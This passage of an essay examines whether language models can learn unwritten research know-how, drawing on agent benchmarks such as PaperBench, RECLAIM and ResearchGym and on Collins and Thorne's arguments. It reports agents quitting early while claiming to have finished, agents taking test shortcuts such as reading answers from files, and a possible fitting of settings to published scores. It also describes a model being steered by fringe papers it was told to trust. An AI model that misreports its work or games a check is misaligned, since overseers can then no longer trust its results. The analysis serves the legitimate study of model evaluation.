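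PaperRepro's collected conventions have this limit by design, because the system discards any pattern that appears in only a few papers. The conventions still helped a great deal, perhaps because new programs are mostly conventional. Li and colleagues found that 72% of the code in PaperRepro's first drafts for recommendation papers, and 78% for time-series papers, was taken directly or adapted from the programs of cited papers.

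### Whether a model can have tacit knowledge of its own

A model that supplies the usual setting may have learned a rule, or it may only have memorised many programs that follow it. The difference matters when the model faces a new kind of program. Budding (2025) approaches this question in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* using the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge.

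Davies used the term differently from Collins. For him, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if nobody can simply read the rule off the system's parts, but a structure inside the system corresponds to the rule and guides its behavior. It doesn't matter whether people have written the rule down, so a language model could have tacit knowledge, in this sense, that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, even though many texts state it. Davies wanted to distinguish tacit knowledge of a rule from merely behaving *as if* one followed it. A program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might be using the ears or the pupils, and its correct answers alone don't show which.

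He set three conditions.

- Semantic description requires the system's inputs and outputs to stand for something. Sentences clearly do.
- Causal systematicity requires inputs that share a meaning to produce their outputs through a shared mechanism. All questions about where the Eiffel Tower is should depend on the same part of the system. A network that had memorised each answer separately would fail, even if all its answers were right.
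- Syntactic structure requires those inputs to have some property in common inside the system, which sets the shared mechanism going.

Davies denied that neural networks of the usual kind could meet the last condition. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no exact feature, nothing ensures that the same mechanism will process both, so causal systematicity fails as well.

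Budding thinks Davies's requirement is too strict. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She argues that this similarity can serve in place of an identical feature, because the network can treat similar inputs alike. As evidence, she cites a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. They looked for the part of the network that stored a fact, then altered its weights so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model usually gave the new answer when they rephrased the question, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. If it had memorised each sentence separately, the change should have affected only one of them.

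Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits did not carry over to rephrased questions, and some changed facts they were not meant to change. Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the method may not show where a fact is stored. The model may also spread a fact over several layers.

If Budding is right, a model can apply a rule without having stored a sentence that states it, as it would need to do with conventions from code. But Meng and colleagues tested facts that people often state. A more relevant experiment would change a model's default for a setting such as PPO's clipping range and check whether the new value appears in every kind of PPO program the model writes.

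### Learning from what experts do

If people can't describe their know-how, a model might still find it in a record of what they did. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with maths tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used online chats with children in the first to fifth grades. Each chat ended with a child's mistake and came with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide: work out the type of error, choose a strategy and identify the intention behind it.

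Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the chats, with both replies, and asked it to extract the experts' way of thinking into a guide. For comparison, it also wrote one guide without seeing any chats and another from the chats but with exactly three steps. The researchers recruited people who had never tutored maths, showed each person one guide or none, and asked them to reply to five mistakes. The analysis covered 456 participants. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the gap below is the average difference between the expert's rating and the novice's.

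| Guide the novices read | Gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, written without chats | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's, from the chats, with three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' own, from interviews | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from the chats, in any form | −0.09 |

The unrestricted guide from the chats reduced the gap by 0.52 points more than the experts' own guide did, a statistically significant difference. When GPT-4o wrote its own replies, they scored 0.25 points higher with the guide from the chats than with the experts' guide, and 0.72 points higher than with no guide.

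The study's title overstates its findings. The advantage of GPT-4o's guide over the experts' guide was mostly in tone. Novices' caring scores improved by 0.82 points more with GPT-4o's guide, while their usefulness scores did not differ significantly. GPT-4o's guide told tutors to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies from people who read it opened with something like "Good try". The interviewed experts had also mentioned encouragement, but their guide listed it as one of about ten possible strategies. So the experts could state this know-how, and GPT-4o mainly gave it more prominence.

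GPT-4o's replies were about as good overall when it used general teaching tips from two university websites as when it used the guide from the chats. The guide did produce more useful replies, by 0.4 points over one set of tips and 0.6 over the other, which is better evidence that the model had learned something specific to maths tutoring. However, GPT-4o both wrote and rated the replies. Experienced tutors who rated a sample agreed with its rankings more closely on caring (a correlation of 0.79) than on usefulness (0.54).

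Other results also suggest that the model was extracting real information from the chats. Guides based on only one to three chats gave low, unstable scores, which settled at a higher level once the model had seen enough chats. Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, got no benefit from the chats. Replies from stronger Claude models followed much the same pattern as GPT-4o's.

A machine-learning version of the study would give a model records of how experienced researchers dealt with failing runs, which would be harder for three reasons. Cho's data set shows a novice and an expert responding to the same mistake, so it records what the expert did differently. Laboratories rarely have two people handle the same broken run, so their logs show only the outcome of the decision that was made, which is known as the selective labels problem. A tutor's reply also contains most of the behaviour to be explained,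 whereas a log leaves out what the researcher saw. Finally, a reader can judge a reply to a child in seconds, but it may take weeks of computing to find out whether stopping a run was a good decision.

### Where the text runs out

A model can infer a private fact only if public documents would have looked different had the fact been different. GPT-3.5 could locate City 50337 because thousands of published distances depended on where it was. But the proportions of web pages, code and books in a company's training data may affect no public text except its models' answers, and many different mixtures could produce similar answers.

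Work that appears after the training data ends is also missing. Cho and colleagues used this gap to rule out the possibility that GPT-4o had copied its answers from the experts' guide, which first appeared online on 16 October 2023, after the model's data stopped on 30 September. In machine learning the gap is a handicap, because conventions change quickly. Users can give a frozen model the newest papers, but those papers have the usual omissions, and the forum threads and copied programs that would fill them in do not exist yet. The model therefore has the least information about the methods that researchers at the frontier are most likely to be using.

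Other choices leave no trace, so more text of the same kind would not help a model learn them. Nobody logs the experiment a researcher didn't run because it reminded her of an old failure. If a colleague talks her out of an idea over lunch, the public record is the same as if she had never thought of it.

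## Whether knowledge shared only in conversation is out of reach

Collins thinks new science mostly takes shape in conversations like that one. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), he and the computer scientist Simon Thorne apply this idea to language models. In their account, a new idea first comes up in talk among a few specialists who know and trust one another. The specialists argue about such ideas, drop most of them, and write down the ones that survive, at first informally and later in journals. Collins and Thorne argue that because language models learn from the writing, they should be reliable on settled science and unreliable at the frontier, where there is little text and sources disagree.

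According to this argument, a given piece of knowledge may eventually be published, as the rule about short leads in a TEA laser was, but by then researchers are talking about something newer, so a model that learns from text is always behind.

Collins had already described in 2024 how people learn whom to believe. Children pick up speech and a sense of truth at home, writing and basic technical ideas at school, and a specialism at university or in an apprenticeship. A language model misses the first stage and starts most of the way through the second, with the whole internet to learn from. Collins thinks a newborn who could miraculously read and got the same start would never form a stable picture of the world, because nobody would have narrowed down what to read. In his view, families and research groups both work by restricting what their members hear.

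### The paper that physicists ignored

The main evidence comes from a 2014 study by Collins of physicists who detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. He sent a small group of them a paper arguing that their type of detector, which compares laser beams sent through long tubes with the air pumped out, could not do the job. The paper was by a physics professor, and one of the group called it "professionally done". The physicists still recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it. Collins used their explanations and his own knowledge of the field to list eight reasons for that decision. The right-hand column below is a guess at what a model could use in place of each.

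| Reason for ignoring the paper | What a model might use |
|---|---|
| Training had directed their attention elsewhere | What the field's papers cite |
| The style seemed wrong in ways they couldn't spell out | Many examples of mainstream and fringe writing |
| They had never heard of the journal | How often other papers mention it |
| They had never heard of the author | The same |
| They had never come across this or similar work by the author | The same |
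| The author had achieved little in science | Publication records |
| The journal and paper drew on a small circle who cite each other | Citation records |
| It was a typical attack on relativity, which the field considers a dead issue | Published rebuttals, and the long silence after them |

Most of these reasons leave traces in text. Collins and Thorne object that nobody could say how much self-citation is too much, but a language model, like a physicist, doesn't need an explicit threshold. They concede that models might "stumble on" similar criteria through reading, but worry that a filter based on what is common in print would also reject every radical new idea. Two of the physicists mentioned the risk of missing an unknown genius, and physicists did consider an improbable claim by Joe Weber, who had earned their respect. But they would have been about as likely as the filter to reject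 an unknown author in an unknown journal.

Results from a second team suggest that a model can learn this sort of judgement from text, at least for old disputes. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about the fine-structure constant, a number in atomic physics that experiments can measure but no accepted theory predicts. Fringe authors often try to derive it from the golden ratio or from ways of packing spheres. GPT-5.1's answers described the golden-ratio link as a coincidence and the sphere-packing derivations as having no theoretical basis. Two physicists scored its five answers between 6 and 10 out of 10. The team then gave the model ten fringe papers, told it to treat them as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work, and asked again. The scores fell to 0 or 1. This shows how someone could mislead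 the public, but it can't show that the model was unable to recognise fringe science, because the team had instructed it not to try.

The models did worse on the same team's questions about less familiar matters. The team asked several models to write up, for a physics journal, the detection of a 1,000-solar-mass black hole merging with a 10-solar-mass neutron star. Only one or two noticed that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the detector could not have picked up such a heavy system, because the frequency of its signal would be too low. A physicist in the field would presumably have objected at once.

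However, the prompt asked for a write-up, not an opinion, so some models may have complied with a request whose flaws they could have identified if asked. Collins, Thorne and two co-authors describe this habit in a June 2026 paper that sorts language models' failures into 13 kinds. According to Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), they call it the "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not the model has a reliable basis for an answer. A research assistant with this habit would run a pointless experiment without objecting. But the habit is a separate problem from lacking knowledge shared only in conversation, and developers may be able to train it away.

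### A game show after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne also ran their own experiment, based on the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three boxes, one of which holds a car and the others goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other boxes to show her a goat, then offers to let her switch to the remaining box. She should switch, because her first choice had a one-in-three chance of being right, so the car is in the remaining box two times out of three.

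In 2023 Colin Fraser asked ChatGPT about a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still recommended switching, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later, models were getting this right. Collins and Thorne think that the models had absorbed the answer from online discussions of Fraser's puzzle, or that developers had put in a correction by hand. They doubt that the models had become better at reasoning.

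Collins and Thorne tested this explanation with a puzzle that nobody had discussed. In the last week of April 2025, they told 20 models that the survivors of an apocalypse were playing the Monty Hall game, and asked whether the contestant should switch. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. All 20 advised switching, and none mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat, which gives milk and meat, to a car with no petrol. A contestant who wants a goat should keep her first box, which holds one two times out of three. Fourteen people also replied. Collins and Thorne set aside four of their replies, and the other ten people all said the goat might now be the better prize.

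The difference is large, but the comparison was not quite even. The people had just had the original puzzle and its solution explained to them, a strong hint that the next question would have a twist. One of the four rejected replies was just "yes", the same advice the models gave.

A bigger problem is that the experiment doesn't test access to conversation. The ten people solved the post-apocalyptic Monty Hall problem with everyday knowledge about food and fuel, not with anything experts had shared only in conversation. There is plenty of writing about both subjects, so the models had almost certainly learned the relevant facts and did not apply them.

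Collins and Thorne call this sort of failure *overshadowing*, and they accept that the term could describe their own result. It happens when so much has been written about a standard problem, and so uniformly, that a model gives the standard answer even when a changed detail makes that answer absurd. They take two examples from Nikhil Anand. He told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked for the probability that the cat would be alive a day later. GPT-4o answered 50%, as if the question were about Schrödinger's cat, which starts the experiment alive. He also asked how a farmer could cross a river with one goat in a boat that holds them both. GPT-4o proposed several trips, because the well-known puzzle also has a wolf and a cabbage.

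Overshadowing could be a serious weakness in machine-learning research. For example, a model might recommend PPO's usual clipping range even after a user has described a training run for which that range is clearly wrong. Fixing this would require making better use of what the model has already read, and recordings of researchers' conversations would not necessarily help.

Collins and Thorne also report a success that fits their explanation badly. Collins tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. They admit they don't know how. It seems unlikely that anybody had published that puzzle, so the model had probably applied the lesson of the glass-door version, or common sense, to a new case. Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two as people write about it. If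 so, testing whether models have improved at anything beyond recall will require a new puzzle each time. Even the newest models in this test are now more than a year and a half old.

### Where machine-learning researchers talk

Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as conversation if the people exchanging them already know each other from meeting in person. This makes the claim that new knowledge forms in conversation easier to accept, because "conversation" then covers nearly all the informal exchange in a laboratory. But it also means that much of the conversation is text. This matters much more for an AI company than for a group of physicists, whose inboxes are closed to other people's models. The company has the messages on its own servers and can train a model on them or let an agent search them.

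Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a leading laboratory's discussion happens in writing. The researchers Owen interviewed relied mostly on informal talk within a project, which could mean talking in person or in a chat channel. Some of the work more or less forces people to write. In code review, for instance, a colleague comments on a proposed change before it goes into the shared program, and the comments stay attached to the change. Marin even conducts some of its discussion in public.

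Messages between people who know each other can be hard for anyone else to follow. "Same as Tuesday, try Anna's fix" records a decision but explains nothing to a reader who wasn't there on Tuesday. Even the tutoring chats that Cho and colleagues used had this problem. Each excerpt contained the last four messages before the tutor's reply, and the maths problem was clear in only 122 of the 280 test excerpts. But their main findings held when GPT-4o could search all 420 training chats instead of having 320 of them in its prompt. A frozen model might likewise find useful information in a company's messages by searching them.

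A company could also record its meetings. Collins and Thorne accept that models can now handle speech, or soon will, and that this might give models more of the tacit knowledge in science. But they argue that scientists control who takes part in their discussions, and that without a similar limit, developers could not keep bad ideas out of large amounts of recorded speech. They also argue that listening is not enough without the right preparation. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and has twice passed as one in a blind test, but he says he would still lack something when judging which papers to ignore, because he never trained in physics as a whole.

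The first reservation has little force inside an AI company, which is already closed to outsiders and chose the people whose messages it would use. The second is harder to assess. A pretrained model has been trained on far more machine-learning text than any student has read, but the dispute is about whether reading can replace an apprenticeship.

Collins holds that someone immersed for long enough in a specialism's language can become fluent in it without learning to do the practical work, as he did with gravitational waves. If the language contains that much of the expertise, a laboratory's messages and transcripts should contain a good deal of it too. Most models would then lack this knowledge because the records belong to somebody else. In Collins's taxonomy, much of it would be concealed knowledge, and the company that owns the records could train its own model on them whenever it liked.

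### Whether machine learning is a "hypernormal" science

Collins and Thorne don't think that all research depends on conversation in this way. They allow that machines could have a role in hypernormal science, a term that *Hypernormal science and its significance* (Collins, Shrager and colleagues, 2023) uses for fields whose members agree so completely about assumptions and methods that any of them can take over another's task after a short introduction. The remaining work is a large number of well-defined puzzles, some of which firms can take on and eventually mechanise.

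Their example is molecular biology, or parts of it. Jeff Shrager, one of the authors, had trained in computing and psychology. He studied molecular biology from textbooks on his commute, volunteered in a laboratory and kept a diary of what he learned. He followed standard recipes from a handbook and ordered custom pieces of DNA online, to which he only had to add water. It took him about a year to learn most of what he needed for an experiment that led to a publication. Critics questioned why he switched the lights on and off abruptly when dawn is gradual, but nobody doubted that his measurements were sound, even though he was a beginner. In gravitational-wave physics, by contrast, researchers are still arguing about how the work should be done when newcomers finish their training and join them.

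Everyday machine-learning engineering looks rather like Shrager's laboratory. Engineers rely heavily on standard libraries, and the ICLR Blog Track's list of 37 details for PPO resembles his handbook. People also teach themselves, as Rahtz did. But in a hypernormal field, standard tools would give the same results, and Hundal and colleagues found that respected implementations of PPO did not. The people who watched Marin's loss curves also disagreed about whether the run was in trouble.

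A field can be hypernormal in some places and not in others. Physicists spent decades working out how to calculate the signal from two merging black holes. Once they could, producing most of the 250,000 or so reference signals that their detectors use was routine computing. A hyperparameter search is similarly routine once somebody has decided what to vary and how to measure success. But Collins and colleagues note that physicists don't outsource their research software, partly because writing it properly requires an understanding of the science that is still changing and exists only in the research groups. The code for a new training method may well require the same kind of understanding. On this view, machines would take over the routine parts of machine learning first, and the routine share would grow as researchers settled more of their disagreements.

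### New results in mathematics

Collins and Thorne say that language models fail when people ask new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing. They compare the models to doctoral students who can do the literature review but not the original thinking. Mathematics has since provided strong evidence against this view. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to a hard problem in a reasonable time. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.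 Nobody had found these proofs before, so the models could not have absorbed them from the literature.

Collins and Thorne could answer that a proof is an unusual kind of result. These proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step, so a mathematician can find out whether one is right without knowing who wrote it, what journal it appeared in or what colleagues say about it in conversation. The eight reasons for ignoring a paper therefore no longer matter. Collins makes a similar exception for chess and other games with complete rules, which a program can master by playing millions of games against itself.

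They might also call the mathematics hypernormal, because they say that any field in which computers contribute new knowledge must be nearly hypernormal. This answer is weaker. The field doesn't meet the 2023 definition, because few mathematicians could take over a colleague's work on the Unique Games Conjecture after a short introduction. Also, if a field became hypernormal whenever a machine succeeded in it, no success could count against the argument.

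A referee called Collins's 2024 paper outdated before it appeared, partly because a newer ChatGPT no longer made up titles when asked about his books. Collins replied that the referee had not explained how the fault was fixed, and that an explanation would be worth having even if it proved him wrong. In mathematics, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably explains part of the improvement. Collins and Thorne's premise that models learn from human writing leaves out this kind of learning, because they mostly treat training after pretraining as a way for people to insert their own judgements by hand.

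Machine learning also has a check, though a weaker one. A training run produces a score, so a model can often test an odd idea without first deciding whether it belongs to the fringe. It was impractical for physicists to build a second detector each time someone criticized the design of the first. But scores can mislead, as the PPO studies showed, and some methods need tests that cost millions. A laboratory can afford very few mistakes in such expensive tests, so what its staff have told each other about earlier runs is most valuable there.

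## Whether AI agents can rebuild a study from its paper

One direct way to test what a model can learn from text is to give an agent a paper without its code and ask it to reproduce the results. An agent that succeeds must have filled in whatever the paper left out, using its pretraining, other papers or runs of its own program. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have lacked a detail, or it may have had everything it needed and written bad code or given up.

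### PaperBench

The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which asked agents to rebuild from scratch 20 of the papers that ICML had highlighted in 2024. The agents could browse the web but were not allowed to look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. Ten of 646 runs broke this rule and scored zero.

The team spent several weeks on each paper, writing a rubric with one of the paper's authors. A rubric is a tree that splits the paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert can check each one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final items. A language model marks each item as passed or failed, and every branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it.

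There are three types of item:

- Code-development items check whether the agent's program appears to contain a correct version of some step.
- Execution items check whether the step actually ran when the team started the program on a fresh machine.
- Result-match items check whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper.

Because the rubrics give partial credit, a score is not the share of papers that an agent reproduced. If the three types of rubric item had equal weight, an agent that passed every code item, half of the execution items and no result items would score 50% without reproducing any results.

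Scores in 2025 were low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main test, at 21.0%, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 13.2%. The other four models scored less than 10%. The agents had up to 12 hours for each paper, but every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, either claiming to have finished or reporting a problem it couldn't solve. Each agent had to provide a script that would run all of a paper's experiments, and these scripts took 5.5 minutes to run on average. Few highlighted ICML papers can be based on experiments that short, so many agents were probably not attempting the full experiments.

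When Starace and colleagues kept agents from stopping early and told them to work piece by piece, o1's score rose to 24.4%. On Code-Dev, a cheaper version of the test that grades only the code items and never runs the program, the same agent scored 43.4%. So o1 lost more than half of the marks for writing the code, and probably a larger share of those for running it and matching the results.

The team also recruited eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first because it wrote code quickly, but it hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. The comparison favoured the people somewhat, since they worked on papers they felt confident about and only the best of three attempts counted.

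PaperBench tests unwritten knowledge only partly, because Starace and colleagues gave the agents and the human participants an addendum of clarifications collected from each paper's authors. It therefore mainly tests whether an agent can do the work once somebody has answered the obvious questions. Raff could get such help only by writing to authors and hoping for a reply. Comparing agents' scores with and without the addenda would show how much the papers' omissions matter.

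### What a score of 93% means

In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published new PaperBench scores. Its own Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 88.8% and 80.3%. These are Code-Dev scores, so they should be compared with the 43.4% reported for o1 less than a year and a half earlier, not with the 21.0% from the full test. Qwen also used a newer model as the judge, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the rise.

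A high Code-Dev score shows that an agent can turn a paper and its authors' clarifications into a program that looks right. Starace and colleagues warn that nobody can fully verify code without running it, and they found only a weak correlation (0.48) between o1's scores on Code-Dev and on the full test. If an agent rebuilt PPO with its library's default epsilon, for example, the program would be wrong, but a judge reading the code would have no reason to object, because the paper doesn't mention the value.

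*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, also points out that an agent can leave the same final files whether it reproduced a paper's number or merely wrote plausible code. Only a record of the run shows which one happened. Of the systems in the survey, 83% release their code, but only 38% release random seeds and execution records.

In December 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex on a ten-paper version of PaperBench without web browsing, and it did better than any of the company's earlier models. A different test, RECLAIM, provides the most informative recent evidence on whether agents can reproduce a paper's results. It also shows how much having the authors' code helps.

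### With the code and without it

Agents now score close to the maximum on CORE-Bench, which supplies the code and data behind each paper. The agent has to install the software, run the program and answer questions about the results. The best agents scored about 20% when the test came out in 2024. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's developers, reports 78% for Claude Opus 4.5, or 95% after people corrected grading errors. The same model had scored 42% with a different scaffold, the software through which a model uses a computer.

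In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) then searched the agents' logs for problems with the test. They found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an existing file. After they corrected the test, the top five agents still scored between 97% and 100%. The best agents also got nearly full marks on 19 further tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics.

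Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents rising scores on CORE-Bench as progress towards original research, since a researcher must be able to reproduce existing work. That is fair, but the test requires little tacit knowledge about a paper's method, because the paper's code, which agents are given, already contains every choice. The benchmark's developers also used only papers whose code they had run themselves in less than 45 minutes. The high scores show that agents can handle installation and routine debugging when the code is sound, but not that they could have written the code.

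*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) covers both situations in one test. It uses one published number from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. An agent had to run its own experiment, using whatever the authors had released, and get a result within a set tolerance of that number. Each of four agents tried every paper once, and a language model checked their logs and outputs.

| What the authors released | Papers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best agent in the group |
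|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 12% | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, did much worse without code. The drop is an inexact measure of missing knowledge, because each row covers different papers, and papers without code may be harder in other ways. An agent without code also has to write more, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

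The 41% is more surprising than the 15%, because the best agent failed on most papers even when it had the code, data and weights. Gaps in the text can't have been the main obstacle there. For seven papers, the released files gave a different setting from the one in the paper, and the agent had to decide which to trust.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so their results probably understate what the best models can do. Their choice of models and CORE-Bench's selection of papers whose code was known to run may explain much of the difference from CORE-Bench's results.

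The agents' mistakes seem to come more from bad habits than from missing knowledge. Of the 132 attempts without code, 13 succeeded. In another 38, the agent wrote out the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. Successful agents that had to rebuild a component usually made such a check before using much computing time. These checks are standard advice, and the ICLR Blog Track's guide to PPO includes several. The advice was probably in the models' training data, but they failed to follow it.

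The agents also gave up early, as in PaperBench. They used 18.5% of their available computing time overall. On the papers with the largest allowance they used 6%, and one attempt in 48 succeeded. Raff, by contrast, kept some of his reproductions open for years.

If unwritten details caused any of the failures, the clearest cases should be among the 76 runs, out of 400, in which the agent carried out the right experiment but didn't get the reported number. Only about 15 of these were attempts without code. Random variation, different hardware or a mistake in the paper could also explain a miss. Salunkhe and colleagues can't distinguish between these causes because nobody has reproduced the same papers by hand on the same machines.

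Missing details have a clearer effect in the social sciences. According to *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents rebuilt a large share of published results without the original code. Many of the remaining discrepancies came from details the papers omitted or left ambiguous, such as which data to exclude. Such statistical analyses usually involve less programming than a new training method, so omissions may stand out more because fewer other things go wrong.

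Working from text alone is also becoming less common in machine learning. Salunkhe and colleagues checked 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found that about 77% had both code and data available, while 13% had only data.

### What PaperRepro recovers, and from where

PaperRepro, the agent that Li and colleagues built to fill in what papers omit, offers a way to compare different sources of missing knowledge. They begin with everything that a programmer must decide in order to rebuild a paper's program, and define four levels of resources:

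- R₀ is the paper alone.
- R₁ adds the papers it cites, with their code.
- R₂ adds execution feedback from the agent's own attempt.
- R₃ adds papers and programs from the same area more widely, with feedback from running those programs.

If Φ is the set of decisions, and R ⊢ φ means that the agent can get decision φ right using the resources R, then the paper's tacit knowledge is

K = {φ ∈ Φ : R₀ ⊬ φ and R₃ ⊢ φ}.

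It consists of the decisions that the agent cannot get right from the paper alone but can with everything else. The agent can first get relational decisions right at R₁, somatic ones at R₂ and collective ones at R₃.

PaperRepro first filters the cited papers. Five language-model reviewers rank them by how useful their programs would be, and the system keeps a few that rank well and on which the reviewers agree. For the relational decisions, it then compares the target paper with each of these and sorts the components of the program into those it can reuse, those it must adapt and those it must write from scratch. When two cited programs offer the same component, the system favors the one from the more relevant paper, with a small bonus for code that needs no changes. In one case, it needed a way to link similar products in a recommendation system, and it chose a version it could reuse unchanged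 over one from another cited program that it would have had to adapt. This matched what the original authors had done.

For the somatic decisions, PaperRepro runs the program, checks the errors and scores, and revises the code until the score is close enough to the published one or it runs out of attempts. For the collective decisions, it consults its list of collected conventions.

PaperRepro's average gap was 10%, compared with 34.7% for the next-best system, AutoReproduce, which also uses code from cited papers. PaperRepro's gap was smallest on long-term forecasting (3.3%) and largest on detecting anomalies in time series (25.4%).

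Li and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time, with these average gaps:

| Part removed | Recommendation | Time series |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Comparison with cited programs | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Conventions from the wider field | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Filter on the cited papers | 44.3% | 47.7% |
| Execution feedback | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Removing execution feedback widened the gap most, by about 40 points, while removing the comparison with cited programs widened it by 11 to 16. This counts against the third premise of the frozen-model argument, since PaperRepro's weights never change and it still recovered a great deal by running code. But PaperRepro's parts overlap, so the increases can't be read as shares of the missing knowledge. For recommendation papers, these increases add up to 109 points, more than the distance between PaperRepro's result and complete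 failure.

The figure for execution feedback also includes ordinary bugs, because a program that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%. Few people would say that fixing a crash caused by arrays of the wrong shape recovers tacit knowledge. If removing the feedback left 43% of the recommendation programs unable to run and the rest exactly as good as before, the average gap would still rise from 10.8% to about 50%.

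A more serious problem is that PaperRepro has access to the published score it is trying to match, so it could keep changing settings until its own result agrees, even if the settings are wrong. Experts who read the programs rated their faithfulness to the papers' methods at 8.45 out of 10, compared with 6.23 for AutoReproduce, so the agreement probably didn't come only from adjusting settings to match the score. But somebody testing a new idea has no published score to match, which makes execution feedback much less useful for working out which choices are right.

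Removing the filter presumably gave the agent more papers to draw on, yet the gap more than quadrupled. This is a problem for the definition of tacit knowledge, which assumes that extra resources never make an agent worse. The Glasgow physicists had similar difficulty telling which printed facts about sapphire mattered.

The definition also depends on the agent, because a decision counts as tacit when a particular model can't work it out from the paper. A better model would therefore reduce a paper's tacit knowledge even if nobody published anything new. Some of PaperRepro's remaining 10% gap may come from private choices, which the definition leaves out, but the experiment can't show how much.

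PaperRepro uses two of Collins's three labels, "somatic" and "collective", differently than he did. Its "somatic" decisions are facts about a program that the agent discovers by running it, and anyone who knew them could write them down in a sentence. Its "collective" knowledge is already a written list that other models can read and use. In Collins's terms, nearly everything PaperRepro recovers is relational. The results are good evidence that agents can recover much of this relational knowledge, but they offer little evidence about the other two kinds.

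### When the method is missing too

Unlike PaperBench, RECLAIM and PaperRepro, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) withholds the method from the agent. It uses five papers that ICML, ICLR and ACL highlighted in 2025, on subjects including reinforcement learning and splitting materials-science text into tokens. The researchers deleted each paper's new method from its code but kept the data, the scoring program and the older methods used for comparison. The agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones, using a single GPU for at most a day.

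An agent built on GPT-5 tried each of the five tasks three times. It beat the older methods in one of its 15 runs, by 11.5%. That run, on explaining predictions about time series, also beat the published method. On average, the agent completed about a quarter of the 39 smaller tasks that made up the five, and its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

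This test differs from reproduction because an agent can succeed with an idea that never occurred to the authors, so it can sometimes make up for missing knowledge with invention. Garikaparthi and colleagues blame the failures on impatience, poor use of time, trouble managing parallel experiments and the model's limited context length. All of these could improve without a new source of know-how. They also mention overconfidence in weak ideas, which is closer to a lack of research judgement. Five tasks are too few to show which problem matters most, and all three models date from 2025.

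### Whether the models had already seen the code

An agent may succeed because the official code was in its training data, a problem known as contamination. This makes the test a less reliable predictor of how the agent would do with a method whose code nobody has released, though it matters little to someone who just wants an old method rebuilt.

PaperBench has become more exposed to contamination over time. The official code for almost all of its papers is online. Starace and colleagues thought the models of early 2025 were probably too old to have learned from it, but warned that later models might. The models Qwen tested in August 2026 came out about two years after the papers. Blocking the authors' websites during the test doesn't remove what a model memorized in training, so the rise from 43% to 93% may reflect both better programming and more memorization.

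Leaks of this kind are common. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, examined base models, which have had pretraining but no later training, on 20 tests. Some models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers not in their input. When the team gave no credit for the leaked items, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

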